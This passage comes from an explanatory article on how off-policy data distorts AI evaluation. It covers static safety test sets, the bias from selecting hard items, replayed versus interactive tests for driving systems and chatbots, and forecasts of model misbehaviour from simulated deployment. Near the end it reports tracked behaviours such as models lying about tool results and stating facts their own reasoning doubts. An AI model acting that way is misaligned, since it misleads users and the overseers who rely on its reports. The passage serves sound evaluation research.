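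The improvement carried over to new problems, with Llama's first-attempt accuracy on the 2025 AIME rising from 38.2% to 61.3%. Other methods would have produced part of that gain, and the reported lead over the strongest alternative was 12%. Prefixes written by Qwen worked about as well for Llama as its own.

Training only on partly solved problems also made the models better at solving the same problems from the beginning, so they did more than memorise the prefixes. This improvement took longer when all the prefixes were very long. On one problem, most of the prefixes mentioned a particular theorem, and the model at first used it in nearly 90% of its continuations. During training it gradually replaced that theorem with another, which it had initially used less than 2% of the time.

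Training directly on the same old solutions with importance weights did much worse than PrefixRL, and its updates were far noisier. PrefixRL does better because it uses another policy's text only as a starting point. The model learns only from its own actions and gets immediate feedback on whether they worked. The method requires a correct old solution and an automatic check of the new one, which are available for mathematics problems but not for many other tasks.

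## What makes a static safety test set off-policy?

Safety testers also reuse old data. A static test set is a fixed collection of test items that doesn't react to the system being tested, and developers often run the same set on several generations of models. Its builders choose the situations, often based on what earlier models got wrong. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which reports on that model's safety tests, includes scores on Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations OpenAI built around cases its existing models handled badly.

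How much of a static set is off-policy for a new model depends on how much of each conversation the builders fixed in advance:

| Fixed in advance | Example | What testers can learn about a new model | What they can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests | How often it gives harmful answers to these requests | How often it would do so with other requests, or later in a conversation |
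| Questions and the conversation so far | Production Benchmarks | How it continues these conversations | How often its own replies would lead to such a point |
| Questions and answers | PKU-SafeRLHF, questions with two recorded answers each | Whether it can tell better answers from worse ones | Which answers it would write |

### Which parts come from the new model

When a test set contains only questions, the new model writes every answer, so the answers are on-policy. A harmful answer is direct evidence that the model can fail, provided the grader is right. The choice of questions is still off-policy, so the failure rate applies only to that mix of questions. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only risks their designers defined beforehand, such as toxic language or known jailbreaks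 (prompts that get around a model's safety training).

A list of single questions also covers only the first state of a conversation. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) ranked the same models on single requests and on longer conversations. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order. GLM-4-32B rose from sixth on single requests to first on conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. The two parts of the test cover different material, so conversation length may not explain all the change.

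A test set with recorded histories can test a model in later states of a conversation, but the model didn't write the replies that led to them. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn tests, calls a test static if the model's response has no effect on the turns that follow. It places most of the MT-Bench family in this group. The original MT-Bench has 80 two-turn dialogues, and the second question stays the same however the model answers the first.

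In the online shop, a recorded conversation might contain the old model's request for confirmation and the customer's "yes". A tester can check that the new model then cancels the right order. But the new model usually cancels without asking, so it would seldom reach this point, and the test skips the decision whether to ask, which causes most of the new model's errors. Results can also depend on which model produced the history. *TurnFlow* (2026) found that borrowed histories shifted results in both directions, depending on their source.

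When the answers are recorded too, the new model can only grade or rank what others wrote. That is a sensible test for a model that will work as a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), for instance, introduces JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 recorded answers on which AI judges tend to disagree. But the judge will later have to grade answers from newer models, which may look different. A model that will talk to users might still write unsafe answers even if a good score shows that it recognises them.

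A dataset with recorded answers can also be used as a questions-only set. For example, a tester can delete the recorded answers from PKU-SafeRLHF and have the new model answer the questions.

### How far recorded answers can mislead

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, gives a limit on how wrong a test on recorded answers can be. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of prompts, $\pi$ the new model's distribution of answers to each prompt, and $q$ the distribution of recorded answers. A loss $\ell(x,y)$ between 0 and 1 says how bad answer $y$ is for prompt $x$. The deployed and measured risks are

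$$R_{\text{deployed}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\ell(x,y)],\qquad R_{\text{measured}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}[\ell(x,y)]$$

and they differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of answers:

$$\left|R_{\text{deployed}}-R_{\text{measured}}\right|\le \text{TV}(\pi,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\left[\frac12\sum_y\left|\pi(y\mid x)-q(y\mid x)\right|\right]$$

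For each prompt, one takes the difference between the two probabilities of every possible answer, ignores the signs, adds the differences up and halves the total. The distance is the average of this over prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. (Razeghi prints the limit with an extra factor of 2, which matters only for losses that can also be negative.)

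In the shop, the old model acts at once 10% of the time and the new one 80%, so the distance is half of 0.7 + 0.7, or 0.7. The limit on the gap is then 70 percentage points. If the loss counted every immediate action as a failure, the measured rate would be 10% and the deployed rate 80%, which is a gap of exactly 70 points. The actual gap in error rates is only 2.8 points, because acting at once rarely causes an error. Razeghi proves that the limit is the best possible for a tester who knows nothing about the loss.

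The limit is nearly useless for long answers. In the earlier example of two models whose word choices differ by only five percentage points at each token, the distance between their answers, and therefore the limit, is about 0.61 after 300 tokens and 0.89 after 1,000, even if the choice of word makes no difference to safety. The distance is also hard to estimate without generating answers from the new model, and a tester who has those answers can grade them directly.

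The measured risk doesn't involve the new model at all, so it comes out the same whichever model the developer plans to release.

The formula also assumes that the test and the deployed system receive the same mixture of prompts. When a test set contains only questions, the new model writes its own answers, so the distance is zero and the formula allows no gap. The actual gap can still be large, because users ask different questions. If the mixtures differ, the limit must also include the total variation distance between them, which can bring it back up to 1.

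The formula also doesn't cover conversations with several turns, where each reply changes the next prompt. *TRACE* (2026), a study of safety in longer conversations, proves that two policies can behave identically on any finite set of recorded prompts, while one is safe at every turn of an attack and the other is unsafe at every turn. This works because the attacker can open with a message longer than any recorded prompt. Every later state contains that message, so none matches a recorded prompt. The proof concerns training data, but the same argument works for a test. Real models are less arbitrary, since one that refuses a request will usually refuse a slightly longer version. But a tester who relies on that consistency is assuming something about how the model generalises that the test doesn't check.

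### What a clean result establishes

Suppose a new model answers 10,000 test questions without a failure. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.03%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.03%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

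The limit holds for questions drawn from the same distribution as the test. Now suppose that 2% of the situations the model meets after release are of a kind that the test never included. The model could fail in every one of them, so the worst case is 0.98 × 0.03% + 2%, or about 2.03%. More questions of the same kind hardly change this:

| Questions, all passed | Highest plausible failure rate on the tested distribution | Worst case if 2% of real situations are untested |
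|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 2.56% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 2.0003% |

A 100% failure rate in the untested situations is unlikely, but the test results don't support any particular lower number. Kaur shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that finding no failures on one distribution places no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless the tester has an independent reason to link the two.

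Even on the tested distribution, 10,000 questions may provide less information than 10,000 independent ones would, because builders often produce many questions from one template, and a model that passes one version will probably pass the others. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of questions by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of questions per template and $\rho$ here is the correlation between their results. With 25 questions per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 questions provide as much information as about 2,900 independent ones. The limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.03% to roughly 0.1%.

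Public safety sets look different from everyday use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests, HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions that users had put to chatbots. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the average similarity was 0.18 between prompts within the benchmarks and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real ones. A measure based on meaning gave almost the same figures. Most users aren't trying to cause harm, though, so the benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers write. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

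If the test covers every kind of request but in the wrong proportions, a tester can reweight the results. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the failure rate in each category by that category's share of real conversations. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. These topics make up about 0.05% and 5.9% of real conversations. The formula therefore predicts one failure on self-harm in about 90,000 conversations and one on sexual content in about 110, which is a difference of roughly 800 times. (The paper prints a lower rate for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

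This calculation is importance weighting with categories in place of actions, so a category missing from the test adds nothing to the total, however common it is in real use. It also assumes that the test requests within each category are typical of what users ask, which is doubtful when the test's builders chose them for being difficult.

### Choosing questions that an older model failed

Suppose a tester has 100,000 prompts. The old model fails half the time on one group of 1,000 prompts and 0.1% of the time on the rest. One run produces about 500 failures in that group and 99 elsewhere. The tester keeps these 599 prompts as a hard test for future models.

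If the tester reruns the old model on the 599 cases it failed the first time, it fails about 250 of them, or 42%, so it seems to have improved even though it hasn't changed.

Suppose a new model also fails on 0.6% of all 100,000 prompts, but its weak spot is an unrelated group of 1,000. The hard test contains only about six prompts from that group, so the new model fails on about 0.6% of the test, or three or four prompts. The old model fails on 42%, so the new one looks seventy times better, even though the two are equally safe. Reweighting can't correct the result, because the 99,401 prompts that the old model passed had no chance of being in the test.

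Two models from the same developer probably share some weaknesses. If half of the new model's weak spot overlaps with the old model's, the new model fails on about 21% of the hard test. The failure rate still appears to have halved, even though the new model is no better than the old one.

Running the old model several times before choosing the prompts removes chance results but makes this bias worse. *FLEX* (2025), a fairness benchmark, ran GPT-3.5 five times on each scenario and dropped those in which it gave a fair answer three or more times. In the example, this rule would keep about 500 prompts, nearly all from the old model's weak spot. The old model would fail on 50% of them and the new one still on 0.6%, an apparent improvement of more than eightyfold.

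The size of the bias depends on how much models share their weaknesses. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this with 18 language models and four sets of reading and common-sense questions. To select hard questions, they used one model at a time to turn each question into a list of numbers, then trained many simple classifiers on these numbers. They removed the questions that enough of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process until few more could be removed. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

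The selected questions were harder for nearly every model. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% on the full set. On the questions selected by one of the strongest models, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. The models therefore shared many weaknesses, but the selection also skewed the comparison between them. A model tested on questions it had helped select nearly always dropped in the ranking, often by several places, and never rose. The order of the other models also depended on which model did the selecting. Some of these differences in ranking are noise, because the scores were so close that a few questions could change a model's place.

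Phang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in ANLI, a dataset of questions that people wrote to fool certain models. In its later rounds, most models scored about as well as guessing, and the model the writers had targeted scored markedly worse than guessing. The researchers had only a few such datasets and are cautious about generalizing from them. All of their models were small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and none of the tasks measured safety.

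Selection also favours questions whose official answer is doubtful. In two of the datasets, five people had labelled each question, and they agreed less about the remaining questions when the selecting model was stronger. A strong model's "errors" include many cases where the label is wrong or the question is ambiguous. OpenAI had this kind of labelling problem in its Production Benchmarks. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hateful content, down from 0.943 for the previous model, but the drop came from requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's rules allow.

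TruthfulQA, a well-known case in safety testing, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its builders discarded many draft questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, then wrote more questions without this filter. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that two related GPT-3 models did significantly better on the unfiltered questions. The version used for filtering is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the selection or measure exactly how much it changed the test.

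A more recent example shows what happens when the selecting model is weaker than the models that take the test. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tried to remove questions from a Ukrainian judges' exam that a model could answer from the four options alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options, in eight random orders, and Ovcharov dropped any item it got right at least five times, which left 8,128 of 11,990 items. Without seeing the questions, Haiku scored 20% on the remaining items, below the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.6 scored 52%. The filter missed clues that only a stronger model could use, though it did pick up something models have in common, since 11 of the 12 other models scored between 52% and 79% on a sample of the rejected items.

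OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says is "expected" given how the prompts were made. Astra's lead therefore combines a real improvement with the effect of selection, in unknown proportions. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training. This helps to show that Astra hadn't merely learned to recognise particular attackers, but Astra still had the advantage of facing attacks aimed at other models. Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that adapted to each model's replies, which is stronger evidence of a real improvement.

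Selected prompts are also a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use. GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to 17.8% of the harassment conversations in the Production Benchmarks, while OpenAI estimated the rate in ordinary traffic at 0.056% of all conversation turns, most of which have nothing to do with harassment.

One way to make selection fairer is to use several models and check the result on one that took no part. JudgeStressTest did this by leaving out one judge at a time, and concluded that its answers were difficult for judges in general. This method can find weaknesses that existing models share, but not a weakness that only a future model will have.

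### Why testers still use static sets

Static test sets take few resources to run, and anyone can repeat the test. If a new model version fails a question that the previous version passed, developers can run both versions on it again and look for the cause. A set of old jailbreaks is useful for this reason, even though developers can learn little from it about new ones.

A test doesn't need many questions to detect common failures. If a model gave harmful answers to 1% of requests like those in AdvBench, it would have only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520 without a failure. Kaur calculates that a model with a 0.5% failure rate is about 14 times as likely to pass them all as one with a 1% rate. The same test is weak at detecting rare failures, since a model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of passing all 520.

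Using the same questions for every model also makes comparisons more precise. Kaur estimates that a tester who gives each model its own sample needs about 3,700 questions per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With shared questions, far fewer can be enough. Suppose both models answer the same 1,000 questions, the old one fails on ten, and the new one fails on five of those ten and no others. If the models were equally safe, each of the five differing results would be equally likely to favour either model, so the chance of all five favouring the new one would be 1 in 32.

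Testers can reduce the work further by keeping only the most informative questions. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) does this with a statistical method from school testing, which estimates each model's ability and how much each question reveals about it. One version builds a short test by repeatedly adding the question that most reduces the uncertainty about a group of existing models. Every new model then gets the same short test, though the result may be less accurate for a model unlike those in the group. Before choosing, the researchers discard questions on which the existing models' results hardly differ. These include any question that every existing model answers safely, so the short test would miss a new model's failure on such a question.

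## How much does replaying a recorded interaction distort a test?

Testers often replay part of a recorded interaction because running a new one takes longer and, in driving, could hurt people. In a replay test, the recorded traffic or user does the same thing whatever the tested system does, while in an interactive test the traffic or user responds to the system. Researchers who ran both kinds of test on the same systems found that replay can leave average scores and rankings nearly unchanged while changing a large share of individual results.

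### Three ways to test a driving system

The simplest method is open-loop scoring. The system receives recorded camera images and plans a path for the next few seconds, and the tester measures how far this path is from the one the driver took. The car never follows the plan, so the next image comes from the recorded drive however bad the plan was.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that turn sensor data into a planned path. It points out that a score based on distance from the human driver's recorded path covers only states the driver reached, so it can't show whether the system would recover from its own mistakes. The score also penalises good alternatives. If the driver overtook a parked van and the system plans to wait behind it, the system scores badly because the two paths are far apart, even if waiting is safe.

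In a closed-loop test, the car follows the system's plan, and the next image shows the view from the car's new position. The other vehicles can either repeat their recorded movements, which makes it a replay test, or react to the tested car.

Suppose the recorded driver was driving at 50 km/h with another car 10 metres behind, and the tested system chooses 40 km/h. The replayed car stays at 50 km/h and hits the tested car after 3.6 seconds, although a real driver would probably have braked. Replay can also make a system look better than it is. If the system cuts in front of a replayed car, that car continues as recorded, while a real one might brake or swerve and cause a different accident.

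### Do open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving?

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for systems that had been evaluated with both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The closed-loop results came from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes with reactive traffic. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced by penalties for collisions and other violations.

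Across seven systems, the rank correlation between distance from the human's path and driving score was −0.36. If distance perfectly predicted driving score, the correlation would be −1, because a smaller distance should mean better driving. UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-lowest driving score. There is little sign of a strong relationship, though seven systems are too few to rule one out. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that a simple network could match the best open-loop results on one dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no data about the road.

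A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, does much better. It also starts from a recorded moment, but it simulates the planned path for four seconds among replayed vehicles and scores what would happen:

$$\text{score}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

Here NC measures avoiding collisions that are the system's fault, DAC staying on the road, TTC keeping a safe time gap, C comfort, and EP progress along the route. Across eight systems, the rank correlation between this score and the driving score was 0.90, and only 3 of the 28 pairs were in the wrong order. The two correlations, −0.36 and 0.90, aren't directly comparable because they come from partly different systems and slightly different closed-loop rules.

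One system, SafeDrive, fell from third place on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, because Bench2Drive can penalise slow driving, but their data fit this explanation poorly. SafeDrive had a higher progress score than both systems that overtook it, and the version of the driving score used for these eight systems leaves out the slow-driving penalty.

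A tester also can't learn from a good ranking how well any of the systems drives. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary turns at junctions. Four systems planned turns on NAVSIM, and 86% to 95% of the plans succeeded under a strict rule. In three closed-loop simulators built from real recordings, the same systems completed 9% to 68% of the turns under a more lenient rule. The recorded human drives passed 88% to 100% of the time.

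The difference comes largely from states that the human driver never reached. One system, garage, planned well from the human's positions inside a junction, where 2% to 3% of its plans strayed more than a metre from the human's path. When it drove by itself, 12% did. Small errors in direction were enough to cause failures. Turning the car 4° towards a system's weaker side as it entered the junction made three systems fail between 18% and 32% of the turns they otherwise passed. But moving the car 5 centimetres sideways caused one failure in 176 runs.

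On 71 failed turns, the researchers also corrected the plans for the car's error in direction, usually by less than 2°. This fixed 36 of the turns, while corrections of the same size in a random direction fixed only 3. A recording of good driving contains hardly any of these small errors, so an open-loop test can't show how a system handles them.

Letting the system drive doesn't by itself make a test accurate, because closed-loop tests can also give different results from one another. WA-JEPA, for example, passed 68% of the turns in one simulator and 9% in another. The five systems whose developers had trained them or reported results on one of the three simulators passed an average of 64% of the turns there and 36% in the other two.

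### Replayed and reactive traffic in the same scenes

The comparisons so far changed several things at once, including the scenes, the images and the scoring. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of replayed traffic. Their testbed turns recordings of real drives into three-dimensional scenes through which a simulated car can take a new path. They ran four planners (systems that choose the car's path) in 55 scenes, with three slightly different starts in each. Each episode lasted up to 12 seconds and ran once with replayed vehicles and once with reactive ones. A reactive vehicle follows its recorded path and speed until something blocks it, then brakes.

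Four of the 660 planned pairs failed for technical reasons. The other 656 gave these results:

| Episodes with a collision that was | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Not the planner's fault | 195 (29.7%) | 9 (1.4%) |
| The planner's fault | 113 (17.2%) | 139 (21.2%) |

A collision counts as the planner's fault unless its car was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. Under replay, 98% of the collisions that weren't the planner's fault were rear-end crashes, largely because of this definition. The planner had braked hard in the two seconds before only 6% of them, so most came from ordinary differences between the planner's driving and the recorded driver's, as in the 50 km/h example.

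At-fault collisions increased by 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to +10. According to the paper's summary, replay undercounts the collisions a planner causes, but this result is too uncertain to establish that. The reactive version can also add vehicles where traffic is light, which gives the planner more vehicles to collide with.

The ranking of the four planners was the same with both kinds of traffic, although neighbouring planners were too close to separate. A tester who counted only at-fault collisions would have reached similar conclusions either way, but one who counted every collision against the planner would have greatly overstated the danger and been wrong about many individual episodes. In at least 186 of the 656 pairs (28%), only one version had a collision that wasn't the planner's fault.

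Simulating reactive traffic requires assumptions about how other drivers behave. When Li and colleagues replaced their testbed's traffic with three simple car-following vehicles, about half of the episodes changed between collision and no collision, compared with 5% to 6% when they repeated the original test. One planner's overall score rose from 0.44 to 0.59. The replacement changed the amount of traffic as well as its behaviour, so these differences give only an upper limit on the effect of behaviour. Nobody has checked whether the testbed's own traffic behaves like real drivers.

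The camera images also get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path. The testbed therefore marks a moment as trusted only if the car is close enough to that path for the planner to detect objects nearly as well as it does on the path. With reactive traffic, 64% of at-fault collisions happened in trusted moments. The other 36% might be partly due to poor images. The 64% figure is approximate because the researchers could calibrate the distance limit for only two of the four planners.

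### A model's earlier replies

In a conversation, a model's earlier replies affect what comes next, much as a car's position does. Laban and colleagues measured this in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) by giving models the same task either all at once or piece by piece over several turns. Models performed substantially worse when they received the task in pieces. They answered too early, made unsupported assumptions and relied too much on what they had already written.

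*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) repeated the comparison with five models on 627 tasks, including programming, mathematics and summarising. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.14 and 0.22 lower when the information arrived gradually than when it came in one prompt. Grok 4.5 scored highest with the whole task in one prompt, but GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell least. A test that puts everything into one prompt will therefore overstate how well these models do in longer conversations, and may not show which of them handles those conversations best.

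Li and colleagues tested how much the models' own earlier replies affected their final answers. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged," and had the model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. The length of the replies doesn't seem to explain the gain, because on a subset of 264 conversations, repeating the word to match the length of the original reply gave almost exactly the same improvement as using it once.

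This small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks requiring calls to outside software and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, where an earlier reply may contain a draft worth keeping. Four models improved, but DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149. A test set with more programming tasks, or a different choice of models, could have produced an overall loss.

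Across the 1,924 conversations with a simple pass or fail, the pass rate rose by about 6 percentage points, but 26% of the individual verdicts changed. Of the 595 original failures, 303 now passed, and 195 of the 1,329 original passes now failed.

Some answers would have changed anyway, because a model can give a different answer when it runs again. The researchers checked this on 40 conversations in which Qwen3-14B's performance had dropped. Final answers written after the edited replies scored 0.36 higher than new final answers written after the original replies. The edits therefore had a real effect in these conversations, though the gain would probably have been smaller in a more typical group.

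The researchers also took 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with a single prompt, replaced one reply at a time, and had the model write all its later replies again. On average, 32% of the replacements in a conversation improved the result, 58% made no difference and 11% made it worse. The influential replies weren't consistently early or late in the conversation.

In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement helped, but each conversation offered about six chances for the result to change, so that figure is easy to overrate. When the researchers repeated 60 replacements with especially large effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs, even with the model set to choose its most likely tokens. Compared with ordinary reruns on 40 Qwen conversations, 57 replacements gave a better result, 35 a worse one and 127 the same, with an average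 gain of 0.085. Earlier replies do affect the result, but one rerun is weak evidence that a particular reply caused a failure.

These experiments are themselves replay tests. A real user who received "Acknowledged." as the reply to a detailed request would probably not have sent the same next message.

### Giving a model another model's conversation

A static test set usually contains conversations with a different model, whose replies differ from the tested model's by more than one word. *TurnFlow* examines this with scenarios in which a user's needs develop over about nine turns. In one, a gym owner with basic coding skills wants a simple booking page, then adds payments, subscriptions and analytics, and finally asks for help building it over a weekend. A reply passes if it explains that the project has become too big and suggests existing software or a developer.

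The same 200 cases gave the following pass rates under four kinds of test:

| What the tested model receives | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| A recorded conversation, with only the last reply left to write | 32.5% |
| Recorded user messages, to which it writes its own replies | 35.0% |
| Messages from a simulated user who responds to its replies | 36.5% |
| The scenario's facts, turn by turn in fixed wording | 43.5% |

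The first three results are 65, 70 and 73 passes, differences that could easily be chance. From these averages, a tester might conclude that recorded conversations are a good substitute for interactive ones. The last method has a noticeably higher pass rate, probably because the fixed wording makes the important facts easier to spot.

The researchers then looked at scenarios where two models had received opposite verdicts after talking to the simulated user. They gave each model the other's record and checked whether its verdict changed. As a control, they also gave models their own records:

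| Record used | Failing model now passes | Passing model now fails | Verdict changes with the model's own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages only | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |
| Whole conversation up to the last reply | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0.0% |

Replies borrowed from another model can clearly influence a test's verdict. If the other model has already warned the gym owner that the project is getting too big, the tested model can read the warning and continue from there. Replaying only the user messages can have a similar effect, because the simulated user wrote them in response to the other model. For example, if the other model overlooked a limit, the user may have repeated it, giving the tested model a reminder that its own replies might not have prompted.

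*TurnFlow* doesn't state the number of pairs, but all four percentages for borrowed records are consistent with 48 pairs in each direction. A sample that small has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the results don't establish that a whole conversation has more influence than the user's messages alone.

The choice of pairs raises a more serious objection. Some of the selected verdicts will be chance results that a rerun would reverse without any influence from another model, as in a hard test built from prompts that a model failed once. Because there are only two verdicts and the other model had the opposite one, every such reversal would count as a move towards the other model's result.

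The control addresses part of this objection. Models that reused their own records nearly always got the same verdict again, so randomness in how they write replies can't explain changes of 46% to 63%. But the control apparently reused the conversation that had led to the original verdict, so it doesn't measure how often the same model would get a different verdict in a new conversation with the simulated user, which might diverge within the first few turns. If that happened in 30% of the selected cases, over half of the effect of borrowed user messages might be ordinary variation between conversations.

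A second interactive run for each selected model would help, as would a replay using a record from a different model that had received the same verdict. If such records rarely changed a verdict, the effect would depend on what the other model had done right or wrong. If they changed many verdicts, almost any unfamiliar history might disturb the result.

Without these comparisons, the experiment shows that the course of a conversation often decides the verdict, but not how much of this effect is specific to the model that produced the conversation. A verdict based on another model's conversation is unreliable either way. If most of the changes come from ordinary variation between runs, a single interactive conversation is unreliable too, and the tester needs several runs per scenario. Swapping the language model that simulates the user changed pass rates by at most four points, but this again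 compares averages, and a simulated user may not behave like a real one.

Another of the paper's experiments supports the view that the course of a conversation matters. When the researchers put all the user's information into one prompt, half of the 320 cases that a model had consistently failed became consistent passes. The effect depended heavily on the type of scenario. In scenarios where the user moves on to carrying out a plan before settling whether it makes sense, only 1 of 64 failures became a pass, and 3 of 22 consistent passes remained passes.

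### When the average is right and the verdicts are wrong

An average hides changes that cancel out. If 15% of verdicts change from fail to pass and 13% change from pass to fail, the pass rate rises by only 2 points although 28% of the verdicts are different. The conversation studies contain three cases of this kind:

| Change to the test | Change in pass rate | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
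| Earlier replies replaced with "Acknowledged." | +6 points | 26% |
| Another model's user messages | −4 points | 50% |
| Another model's whole conversation | +1 point | 61% |

The first row covers the 1,924 pass-or-fail conversations from Li and colleagues. The other rows come from *TurnFlow* and assume equal numbers of pairs in both directions. Those pairs include only cases where the models disagreed, so the share of changed verdicts over a whole test set would be lower. Assuming equal numbers also makes the changes more likely to cancel out.

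In practice, the changed verdicts may not cancel out. Suppose a strong model passes 60 of 100 scenarios and a weaker one passes 40. Both pass 30 of the same scenarios, so 30 are passed only by the strong model and 10 only by the weaker one. A tester then gives the weaker model the strong one's conversations, and its verdict changes in half of the scenarios where the two models had differed. It gains 15 passes and loses 5, so its score rises from 40 to 50. The gap between the models shrinks from 20 points to 10, though neither model has changed. The ranking is still correct, which is one reason a tester might not notice the problem.

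Whether this distortion matters depends on what the developer wants to know. A developer choosing between two driving systems may only need to know which is better, and replay seems able to show that in some cases. But checking whether a new model still makes a particular mistake requires a correct result for that specific case, and replaying the old conversation can give the wrong one.

Safety testers are often in the second position, because they look for rare failures and try to fix each one. Suppose a new model would fail in 10 of 1,000 interactive conversations, and the developer tests it on conversations recorded with an older model. Using the recordings hides half of the real failures and causes new ones in 0.5% of the other 990 conversations. The test then finds about 10 failures, which matches the true rate of 1%. But about five of them would not occur in the model's own conversations,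 and the developer has missed five real failures.

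## Can past user conversations predict how an unreleased model will behave?

If a developer only wants to know how often a new model will misbehave, wrong verdicts on individual cases matter less, as long as they roughly cancel out. OpenAI has tested this kind of estimate with a method it calls deployment simulation. The unreleased model writes the next reply in conversations that users had with an older model, and OpenAI counts the bad replies. After release, it compares the count with real traffic.

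For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the real rate. But overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the rates would not change from the previous model.

### How the simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from the older model's traffic. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and delete the rest.
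2. Have the new model write the next reply to each prefix.
3. Run an automated search through these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another model grade every reply for each listed misbehaviour, using fixed instructions. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

The new model's reply is on-policy, but the conversation prefix is off-policy because the older model wrote the earlier replies and users wrote their messages in response to them. Users may also ask a new model for different things in their first message.

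In the online shop, the developer could give the new model the opening messages of old conversations. The model would act at once in 80% of them, and its measured error rate would be the correct 4.2% without any importance weights. Later messages are harder to use, because the new model would face an annoyed customer about 40 times in 1,000 conversations, while the old records contain only about five such cases. If the new model then denied its mistake half the time, it would do so in 20 of 1,000 real conversations, but the simulation would predict 2.5.

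### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, around 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts, coding traffic and conversations with attached files, so the results cover only part of OpenAI's traffic.

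Of the 20 categories tracked, eleven concern content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine mostly concern misleading or unhelpful conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned. GPT-5 did the grading.

One comparison was between the simulation and the difficult prompts behind OpenAI's published safety scores. These prompts cover nine of the content categories and have the selection problem of any test built from old failures. Over three releases, the real rates of these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was right in 4 of 4 cases and the difficult prompts in 2 of 4.

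The two methods differ in five cases, all concerning extremism or violent wrongdoing. No model had failed any of the difficult prompts on extremism, so their results gave a prediction of no change in three cases, which counted as wrong. The simulation was right in all three, but on very little data. For GPT-5.4, its extremism rate rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, which at roughly 200,000 simulated replies would be an increase from one flagged reply to two.

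The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
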